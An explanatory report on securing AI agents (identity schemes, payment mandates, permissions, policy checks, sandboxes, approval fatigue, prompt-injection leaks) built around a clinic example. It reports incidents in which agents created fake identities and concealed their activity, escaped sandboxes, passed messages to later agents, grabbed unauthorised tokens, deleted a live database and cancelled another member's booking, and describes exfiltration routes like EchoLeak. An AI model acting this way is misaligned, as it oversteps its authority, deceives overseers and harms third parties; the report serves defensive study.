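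2. The agent compares offers and asks one supplier for five boxes. The supplier signs the cart, which lists the goods, the total of €310 and the delivery terms, and so commits itself to that price.
3. If the nurse is available, the phone displays the cart and the nurse signs it too, which makes it a cart mandate. If the nurse is busy on the ward, the agent continues under the intent mandate alone.
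4. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the clinic's bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether a person was present at the purchase.
5. The parties check the signatures, the supplier's name, the expiry time and that 310 ≤ 500 before the money moves.

The two ways of completing step 3 offer very different protection. A nurse who sees the final cart can notice an unfamiliar shop or a wrong quantity. Without that step, protection depends entirely on how tightly the intent mandate is written. If it had not named the suppliers, the fraudulent shop with its €480 of dressings would have passed every check. A limit written as a sentence ("please stay under €500") is weaker than a number in its own field, because the agent's model has to interpret it. Like the clinic's access token, an intent mandate does not track spending, so the total has to be tracked separately.

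Mandates are most useful after something has gone wrong. If the supplier sends 50 boxes, the clinic can show the signed cart to prove what it ordered. If the agent ordered the wrong kind of dressing, the records will show that the nurse asked for one thing and the agent chose another, but they don't determine who pays. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, so such disputes fall under contracts, card rules and general law.

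Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop decide whether to let an agent in. It builds on the same signed requests as Web Bot Auth. Visa vets the agent and lists its key, and the agent's signature covers the shop's address and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay instead replaces the card number with a payment token tied to a registered agent and to limits that the cardholder has set, so a thief who steals the token can do less with it than with the card number.

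The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on ways to link an agent to its user. A passkey is a private key on a phone or computer that the device uses only after its owner unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint. An agent cannot supply the fingerprint, and letting it keep the passkey unlocked would be unwise. FIDO is therefore considering giving agents their own authenticators, bound to a user's identity.

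| Scheme | What the shop or bank gets | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Proof of which operator sent the request | No evidence about the user | Individual draft, revised August 2026 |
| AP2 | Signed records of the instruction, cart and payment | A bad choice within the limits still passes | First version published September 2025 |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Proof that Visa has approved the agent | Depends on Visa's vetting | Introduced October 2025 |
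| Mastercard Agent Pay | A payment token tied to one agent | Covers only Mastercard payments | Introduced April 2025 |
| FIDO's agent authenticators | A link between an agent and its user | Still being designed | In early phases in August 2026, according to Fisher |

A single purchase could use several of these: a signed request to enter the shop, a mandate to record the order and a payment token to pay. But a shop that supports one may not support the others. Otsuka and colleagues complain that products for identifying agents use incompatible credential formats, rely on different authorities and define delegation differently. A small supplier will probably support whatever its payment company builds in.

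### Revealing one fact about the buyer

Some suppliers may sell certain products only to licensed healthcare providers. The clinic's agent could send a copy of the licence, but this would also disclose the licence number, the director's name and every service the clinic offers. A verifiable credential is a signed digital document. Its holder can present it to anyone, and the recipient can check it without contacting the issuer. With selective disclosure, the holder chooses which fields to reveal.

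The IETF finished a standard for this, *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), in November 2025. The licensing authority gives each field *i* a long random number, called a salt, and computes

*dᵢ* = H(saltᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ)

The authority signs the list of hashes instead of the fields. To show that the clinic has a licence, the agent's software sends the signed list together with the salt, name and value of that one field. The supplier hashes the three, checks that the result is in the list and verifies the authority's signature. The salts prevent the supplier from learning anything useful from the other hashes. Without them, it could hash all million possible six-digit licence numbers in well under a second and look for a match. The authority can also bind the credential to the agent's key, as with key-bound tokens, so that a copy can't be used without the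 key.

The signed list is the weak point for privacy because it is the same at every presentation, so two suppliers can tell that they have met the same buyer even if neither learned its name. To prevent this, the authority can issue a batch of credentials with different salts and keys, and the agent can use each one once. Suppliers could still match their records with those of the authority, which saw the whole batch. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it, can prevent that too.

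### Personhood credentials

The operators of an online forum may want to know that a hundred accounts belong to about a hundred people, even if they don't care whether a visitor has a licence. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential for this purpose in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential. That person can then prove to a website that they hold one without revealing which one.

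The proposal has two requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and websites cannot link that person's activity across sites, even if they conspire with each other or with the issuer. One way to get both is to compute a different pseudonym for each site from a secret *k* in the credential:

pseudonym = F(*k*, site's address)

A keyed hash, F, computes a person's pseudonym for each site from their secret key, *k*. The person always gets the same pseudonym at one site, but nobody without *k* can connect it to their pseudonyms elsewhere. A zero-knowledge proof shows that *k* belongs to a valid credential. If a site bans the pseudonym, the person can't return under a new one.

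A personhood credential does not show that a person is at the keyboard, because its holder can lend it to an agent. Adler and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since the agent could then show that a real person stands behind it. The holder can also sell the credential. Because no single issuer will suit everyone, a site may accept several. If it accepts five, one person could open five accounts, still far fewer than a bot can open today.

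The larger objection is to the power of the issuers. A government that can refuse a credential can shut a critic out of every site that demands one, and people without identity documents may never qualify. Adler and colleagues acknowledge these dangers and favour a choice of issuers. Having several issuers makes exclusion less likely, but it also lets one person hold more accounts, which the credentials are meant to limit.

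### Can a site use the identifier to track people?

Websites can track an agent that signs everything it does. Under Web Bot Auth, how much this reveals about a user depends on how many users share the operator's key. A signature from a company with millions of customers reveals little about any one of them. If the clinic runs its own agent under its own key, every site the agent visits can recognise the clinic and compare records with other sites.

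One option is to identify only the operator and let it deal with misbehaviour among its own users. This protects privacy by hiding each user among the operator's other users, but a shop with one abusive visitor must then either trust the operator to find that visitor or block all of the operator's users. Another option is to use pairwise identifiers, which are different for each site. These help only if nothing else in the request, such as a delivery address or card number, identifies the clinic.

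Anonymous tokens go further. Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards finished in 2024, lets an issuer vouch for a visitor without being able to recognise the token later. One version uses a blind signature. The issuer has an RSA key with the public numbers *N* and *e* and the private number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original, modulo *N*. The agent's software picks a random token *x* and a random blinding number *r*, and sends

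*b* = H(*x*) · *r*ᵉ mod *N*

The issuer checks that it is dealing with a customer in good standing and returns

*b*ᵈ = H(*x*)ᵈ · *r* mod *N*

The software divides the issuer's reply by *r* and keeps the result, *s* = H(*x*)ᵈ, which is a valid signature on *x*. A shop accepts *x* and *s* if *s*ᵉ equals H(*x*) modulo *N* and nobody has spent *x* there before. The issuer saw only *b*, which looked random because of *r*, so it can't match *b* to *x* even if the shop hands over its records. If the agent fetches one token at 8:00 and spends it at 8:01, the timing may reveal the match, so the agent should fetch tokens in batches.

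The issuer can still limit abuse by giving each customer, say, 50 tokens a day, but it cannot find the customer who misused one. That seems acceptable for reading a price list but not for placing an order, where anonymity gains little anyway because the supplier has to know where to send the boxes. The clinic could browse with anonymous tokens and use its name only when it buys, if the shops accept both.

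### Few agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agent products. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that the product tells users or websites by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven published a stable user-agent string and a range of network addresses that a site could check it against. At least six presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. The index relies on public documents and what companies chose to tell the researchers, so a few products may do better than it suggests. Some have also changed since.

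Developers have a good reason not to identify their agents, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it. This is the issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorize such products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

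In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It based its decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and did not decide whose permission counts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under either law.

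Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The Assistant can therefore keep shopping while the case continues in the district court, where neither side has yet won on the merits.

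The ruling gives agents less freedom than the headlines implied. Cooley says an agent could still fall under the anti-hacking laws if its developer's servers contact the website directly or its developer controls it more closely. The judges also left open claims based on contract or tort. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but thinks Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". In comments added to the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where this leaves the users. If they, rather than Perplexity, accessed the site, Amazon may have claims against them, and a footnote in the opinion confirms that it can regulate their access through its terms of service. A clinic that sends an agent to a shop should therefore read the shop's terms, even if the clinic is outside the western United States and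 the ruling doesn't bind its courts.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in Web Bot Auth. An honest operator that signs its agent's requests can no longer disguise the agent, and if shops mostly use signatures to turn agents away, fewer operators will sign. Shops that want signatures will have to offer something in return, such as faster access or fewer CAPTCHAs.

### Agents that do not take part

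Some agents will not identify themselves. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) published its analysis of a July incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The model had only been told to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* from August describes how the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities on GitHub, which hosted the project, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It reached GitHub partly through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

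The test conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some runs also had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, although it behaved similarly in some runs without that fault. Of 122 runs with seven models, 10 included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no resulting harm.

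In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model behaved this way because it took everything for a simulation. They replayed the situation in simulated copies. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour to a lesser degree. Instructing an agent like this to be honest will not make it reliably disclose what it is.

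None of the schemes above would have exposed the fake accounts. Web Bot Auth identifies only agents whose operators sign their requests, and a missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is an agent, since nearly all human visitors lack one too. The accounts also didn't each correspond to one agent. An agent in the test left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Requiring a personhood credential for each account would have made it much harder to create several fake contributors, but it would also have kept out volunteers who have no credential or don't want to show one. An agent might still have borrowed or stolen a credential.

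The maintainer stopped the attack by examining the code and refusing it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance, so projects should not count on such vigilance every time. They can require a second reviewer for code from new accounts and ignore how many strangers support a change.

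A shop can likewise base its rules for unidentified visitors on what they are trying to do. Reading a few prices is harmless whoever does it, so the shop can allow that and slow down anyone who requests thousands. If a clinic it has never heard of orders €310 of dressings on credit, the shop should ask for payment in advance or call the clinic on a number from a public register, not the one in the order, before shipping.

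## Limiting the data and actions an agent can reach

The clinic's own agent passes every identity check, so the damage it can do depends on which data and actions it can reach. Tokens can carry narrow permissions, but someone first has to decide what to permit.

### Setting permissions task by task

The clinic can work them out in four steps:

1. List the agent's tasks. "Help with supplies" is too vague, because almost any access would fit it.
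2. Write down the data and tools that each task needs.
3. Write down the worst action that each permission allows, assuming that an attacker controls the agent.
4. Remove the permission if the task can do without it. Otherwise, narrow it until the clinic could live with the worst action.

| Task | First draft | Worst action it allows | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Read and send email from the whole mailbox | Forwards patients' letters to a stranger | Read one folder of supplier email, send nothing |
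| Estimate demand | Read full patient records | Reveals every patient's diagnosis | Read the ward and time of wound-care appointments |
| Order supplies | Place any order the nurse could place | Spends the ward's budget at a fraudulent shop | Spend up to €500 a day at two named suppliers |
| Deliver | Send the robot any command | Parks the robot across an emergency exit | Request deliveries to wards 2 and 3 before 16:00 |

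The mail server should use verified sender addresses to decide which messages go into the supplier folder, so that fewer strangers can send text that the agent will read. A criminal who takes over a supplier's account can still send the agent messages.

Permissions can also be riskier in combination than separately. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a support agent that combines customer records, a knowledge base and an email tool, and sends sensitive records outside the company. With its permissions narrowed, the clinic's agent can read appointment times but can't send email. It could still type the appointment times into the comment field of an order, which is one reason to track data after an agent has read it.

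Narrow permissions can block useful actions. If both suppliers run out of dressings, the agent can't buy from a third, so a nurse has to place the order.

### Checking every tool call outside the model

The clinic could write these limits into the agent's instructions, but the model may not follow them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) notes that many products keep their rules in a text file that the model reads. These products then rely on the model to enforce the rules, even though an injection may have taken it over.

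A policy check is a separate program between the agent and its tools. The model proposes a call, and the program allows or refuses it. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the decision should rest on who is asking, the action, the resource and the conditions. For the clinic's €310 order, the program would receive:

- Who: the supply agent, acting for nurse 27
- Action: create an order
- Resource: the clinic's account at the first supplier
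- Conditions: €310, Monday at 10:15, nothing spent yet today

The identity comes from a verified token and the day's spending from the clinic's records, because the model could be wrong about either. A simple rule for the decision is

allow(call) ⇔ no "forbid" rule matches the call, and at least one "allow" rule does

The program therefore refuses any call that the rules don't mention. It also refuses an order that would take the day's total over €500.

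Some systems make this decision once, at start-up, and reuse the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance from May, gives an example of the risk. A company adds another firm's scheduling component to its customer-support agent and gives the component broad access from the start. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on its saved decisions, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check each time. At the clinic, a decision saved at 8:00 would still let the agent order at 11:00 even if the clinic had suspended the nurse at 9:00.

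The agencies recommend a central decision point that checks every request while the agent runs. Fisher mentions AuthZEN, a specification that gives tools a standard way to query one. But if the decision point fails, every agent stops, because a safe system has to refuse calls it cannot check.

### Roles, attributes and rules written for one task

| Approach | Basis of the decision | Example at the clinic | Main weakness |
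|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The job of the user or agent | Supply agents may read the appointment list | Gives the same access for every task |
| Attribute-based | Facts about the caller, the data and the situation | Supply agents may read ward and time while a stock request is open | Staff must write the rules and keep the facts accurate |
| Task-generated | Rules that a model writes for one request | For this request, search supplier email for "dressings" | The model may write bad rules |

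The Coalition for Secure AI prefers to base agents' access on attributes rather than roles because an agent's task and risk can change from minute to minute. Rules for a single task can limit access further, but writing them by hand for every task would take too long.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and an ordinary program enforces them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack, which need approval because they add permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that one recipient, which needs no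 approval. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the attempt.

The injected message might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent deals with this by comparing each new policy with the old one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* takes effect without approval only if

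*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program for logical problems, searches for a call that *P′* allows and *P* doesn't. If it finds one, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues kept their rule language simple enough for the solver to determine whether such a call exists.

In tests with GPT-4o on simulated tasks that contained injected instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent still did its ordinary tasks about as well, and with other models it did at most slightly worse.

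In these tests, the software approved every added permission automatically, as a careless user would. With a human reviewer, the AgentDojo rate fell to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-minded reviewer who would never, for example, allow payments to just anyone. A tired nurse might allow them, but would have few requests to review because only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

The tests leave out an attack that matters to the clinic. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo tasks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions. For the same reason, it couldn't stop an email that persuades the clinic's agent to choose the more expensive of the two approved suppliers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent covers only tool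 calls, not harmful text in the agent's answers, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Models make mistakes too, and Wang and colleagues cite another system, AgentSpec, whose generated rules covered only 71% of the necessary restrictions.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones resist more attacks unaided. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The clinic could use attribute-based rules as a fixed outer limit and let a model write narrower rules inside it. Progent supports this arrangement, because a generated rule cannot override an organisation's ban.

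### Credential brokers

Agents sometimes look for access that nobody gave them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two incidents with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that did not involve an attacker. After a login error, one agent searched settings and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking the user. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

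The IETF's draft for AI agents forbids giving the model access to credentials. One way to follow that rule is to use a credential broker, a separate program that submits each order to the policy check. If the order is approved, the broker obtains a token for that order alone and sends the request with the token attached. It also removes any credentials from the supplier's reply before the model reads it. The Coalition for Secure AI assigns a similar role to gateways, which accept the agent's credential but pass only one with narrower permissions to the next service.

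The broker needs its own user account or its own computer. If it shares the agent's account, an agent that can run commands can also read the broker's files. Staff should also delete old keys from configuration files, since the broker can't protect copies stored outside it. Because the broker can obtain access to everything the agent uses, it becomes the most valuable target in the system.

### Sandboxes on a user's own computer

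An agent on a pharmacist's laptop usually runs under the pharmacist's account and can open every file the pharmacist can, including saved passwords. Fisher suggests running such agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. The clinic's container might include one folder with the order spreadsheet and allow connections only to the ordering service. The operating system enforces these limits, so a prompt injection can't remove them by manipulating the model.

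Coding agents differ in how much they restrict access by default. OpenAI's Codex runs in a container without network access, while Aider has no sandbox. Wang and colleagues describe Codex's approach as safe but obstructive, and Aider's as convenient but prone to incidents. Sandboxes also tend to loosen over time, because each click on "always allow" widens the agent's access and nothing narrows it again. The clinic can prevent this by restoring the original settings at the start of every task.

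A sandbox with the wrong settings offers little protection. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during development work, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that allowed writing to the live system. Capable agents may also escape their sandbox. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents exploited the company's testing infrastructure for weeks, then left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

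### What an agent may remember

Many agents save notes and read them again in later tasks. This memory can leak or prolong an attack. If an email with injected instructions gets the agent to note "send a copy of each order to this address", that note may affect every order from then on. Memory can also mix up people's data, as in the Coalition for Secure AI's example of an analytics agent that reuses one customer's data in work for another.

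The clinic can let the agent save only fixed fields, such as supplier, product, price and date, which leave little room for instructions. Each entry should include its source and an expiry date, and each ward should have a separate memory. The agent can delete prices after 30 days, when they are probably out of date.

The longer an agent keeps patients' data, the more an intruder can find. An agent that reads *r* records a day and keeps each for *T* days holds *rT* records in memory. If it reads one record for each of 40 daily appointments, it holds 14,600 records after a year, but at most 40 if the software clears its memory every night. Auditors may need some records for longer, but those belong in a log that the agent can't change.

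These limits have to cover every place where the agent can write something and read it later. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident left messages for later agents inside the company's systems, sharing credentials and methods of attack. Staff accidentally wiped these messages while dealing with a server outage, but according to Axios, the agents found another way to communicate within two days.

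### Human approval and its fatigue

A person can catch mistakes that no rule anticipates, and Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. But because most requests are harmless, users easily get into the habit of clicking "allow" without reading, as Fisher warns. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats attention as limited. A reviewer who can read each of five requests is likely to approve a malicious one after three hundred routine ones.

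Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are safe. The paper also describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks, with one permission prompt in each session replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6% refused the command. An automated classifier, a model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

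Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but even the fresh testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands, so asking less often won't be enough if people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

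Anthropic published its study to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had no files of their own at stake. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, often because it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. But in the study, testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding human review would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

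People seem to pay more attention when they approve a whole plan than when they approve single requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, though, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice an attack. A plan approved at 8:00 also can't account for an email that the agent reads at 8:05. The policy check has to keep the agent to the plan and require new approval for any departure from it.

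People aren't necessarily better at setting rules in advance than at approving actions one by one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

The other option is to ask only about rare, high-impact steps. Microsoft argued for this in comments to NIST, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logs and later checks may be enough for low-risk steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators must decide which steps count as high-impact. If the agent decided, an injection could make it classify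 a fraudulent payment as routine. Like the spending limit, the threshold should apply to the day's total.

The two options can be used together. At the clinic, the nurse could approve the plan for Monday's order and get a second request only if something unusual happens, such as a change in the supplier's bank details. That request should show the old and new account numbers, the total, and whether the clinic can still cancel. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, also recommend letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. If the nurse can reject only the single payment, the agent may try another way to pay the new account.

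### The gym booking of August 2026

None of these controls on the agent can replace checks by the service it uses. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported on an Australian man, Andrew, who had asked his agent to book gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, and found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. As a test, it removed the person in first place, then told him that the booking software had "zero authorisations checks" on cancelling other people's reservations. Andrew asked the agent to undo the removal, but it couldn't.

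The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice about the case the next day, based on the ABC report. There is some reason to doubt Andrew's account. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, and that many readers didn't believe him. But the flaw he described is well known in web services, and the lesson holds even if his story is untrue.

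Andrew was a real member and had given the agent permission to use his account, so a stronger login would not have helped. A policy check on his computer could have banned all cancellations. To permit only his own, it would have needed to know whose reservation each one was, and only the gym's system had reliable records of that. The gym needed to check, for every cancellation, that

owner(reservation) = member making the request

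OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse to do such things. But a gym can't choose which models its members use, and Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, expects AI systems to find and exploit any vulnerability. The Australian Signals Directorate advises online services to scan their software for flaws and individuals to review what their agents do, especially where other users may be affected.

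The clinic is in the gym's position as well as Andrew's, because other agents use its ordering service and send requests to its robot. The ordering service and the robot each need to do their own check of every request, even when it comes from the clinic's own agent with a valid token. Staff can test the ordering service by logging in as one ward and trying to cancel another ward's order.

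## Stopping data leaks when an agent reads hostile text

Patients' data can leave the clinic even when every request passes its check. Suppose the clinic now lets its agent answer supplier email because nurses spend so much time arranging deliveries. A nurse asks the agent to answer a supplier's question about next week's delivery and to pick a time when few patients are coming in for wound care. The agent opens the email, looks up next week's appointments and writes a reply. But the email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to paste the whole appointment list into the reply.

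The policy check allows all three calls because the agent may read the supplier folder, read the ward and time of wound-care appointments, and write to an approved supplier. The list contains no names, but anyone who knows that a neighbour visited the clinic on Tuesday at 10:20 can now work out why. The clinic can't solve this by withdrawing a permission, because the nurse's request needs all three.

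### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An injected instruction can leak data only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that an outsider can influence, and has some way to send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. The resulting design rule is to give an agent at most two of the three during any one task. Meta published a version of this rule that October as *Agents Rule of Two*, which requires human supervision for an agent that needs all three.

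The clinic can follow the rule by splitting the nurse's request into two sessions. The first reads the appointment list and writes down three quiet times, with no access to email. The second reads the supplier's email and replies using those three times. It has no access to the appointment list, so the hidden instruction in the email cannot make it paste the list.

Besides email, an agent can send data out through channels that are easy to overlook, such as the comment field of an order, the text of a web search or the address of a picture that a browser loads automatically. Saved notes can also undo the split if the first session stores the list where the second can read it. The rule mainly addresses leaks, and an agent with no private data can still obey an injected instruction to order the wrong goods. This is why Meta groups changes to outside systems with sending data.

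Splitting works for a few tasks that the clinic knows in advance, but it works poorly for general assistants because people buy them to handle requests that nobody planned for.

### EchoLeak and later cases

EchoLeak was a leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. The security firm Aim Security found it and published an account in June 2025. An outsider only had to send the employee an email, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could pick up that email along with confidential documents. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put confidential text into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the text to the outsider.

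Several safeguards failed one after another. A filter for injected instructions let the email through because the email's wording seemed to address a human reader. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites but missed some link formats. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved service would forward requests to other sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customer had been affected.

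That repair closed one route, but assistants still combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and researchers keep finding new routes. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports on SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer records through prompt injection and DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. A DNS lookup sends the requested name to outside servers, so data hidden in the name can leave even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how Atlassian's Rovo agent leaked project tickets and internal documents, despite settings that let an organisation restrict the agent's web searches. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on 5 December 2026,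 reports three similar methods, together called ReLeak, that also target Copilot and need no click.

### Training and filtering

Many defences try to make the model ignore injected instructions. During training, a developer can show the model tool results that contain instructions and reward it for continuing the user's task. The instruction hierarchy is one such method, which trains the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools. Another is StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers that the software strips from incoming text.

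Other defences don't change the model. With spotlighting, the software marks all untrusted text, for instance with a special character between words, so that the model can tell where it begins and ends. A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an instruction. With a tool filter, the model lists the tools the task needs at the start, and the software removes the rest. The clinic's agent would keep its email tool with this filter, because the nurse asked for a reply.

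According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, many of the company's products filter tool results before the model acts on them, and Claude Code adds a second filter, its classifier for actions. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. But the same attacks may fool both filters, such as an email that reads like a routine business request, and then the share that gets through is closer to 10%.

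*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classifies training, marking and detection as heuristics. These defenses may make a successful attack less likely, but they can't guarantee that a given hostile email will fail.

### Attack rates in the system cards of 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards show large improvements between February and July. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for the two later models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

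| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
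| Claude Opus 5 | Operating a browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The same model can be safe in one setting and easy to attack in another, so the clinic should look for a test that resembles its own use. The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker's chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 79%

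In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach that level, probably because some situations were easy to exploit while nearly every attempt failed in others. An average therefore doesn't show how exposed a particular task is. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, which is encouraging but doesn't mean that its true failure rate is zero.

Even a 2% success rate is high when an attacker can send the same emails to many targets. If that rate held in real inboxes, an attacker who tried 15 variants on each of 1,000 clinics would succeed at about 20 of them.

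Gray Swan, a security company, built its benchmark from public competitions in which people tried to trick leading models. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the company chose because they worked across several models. Fable 5.1, released in September, did better on the benchmark than any earlier Claude model. The attacks are fixed, so the benchmark does not measure how well a model resists new attacks written by someone who has studied its defences. Anthropic notes that models used in the competitions typically do worse, since people often tailored their attacks to those models.

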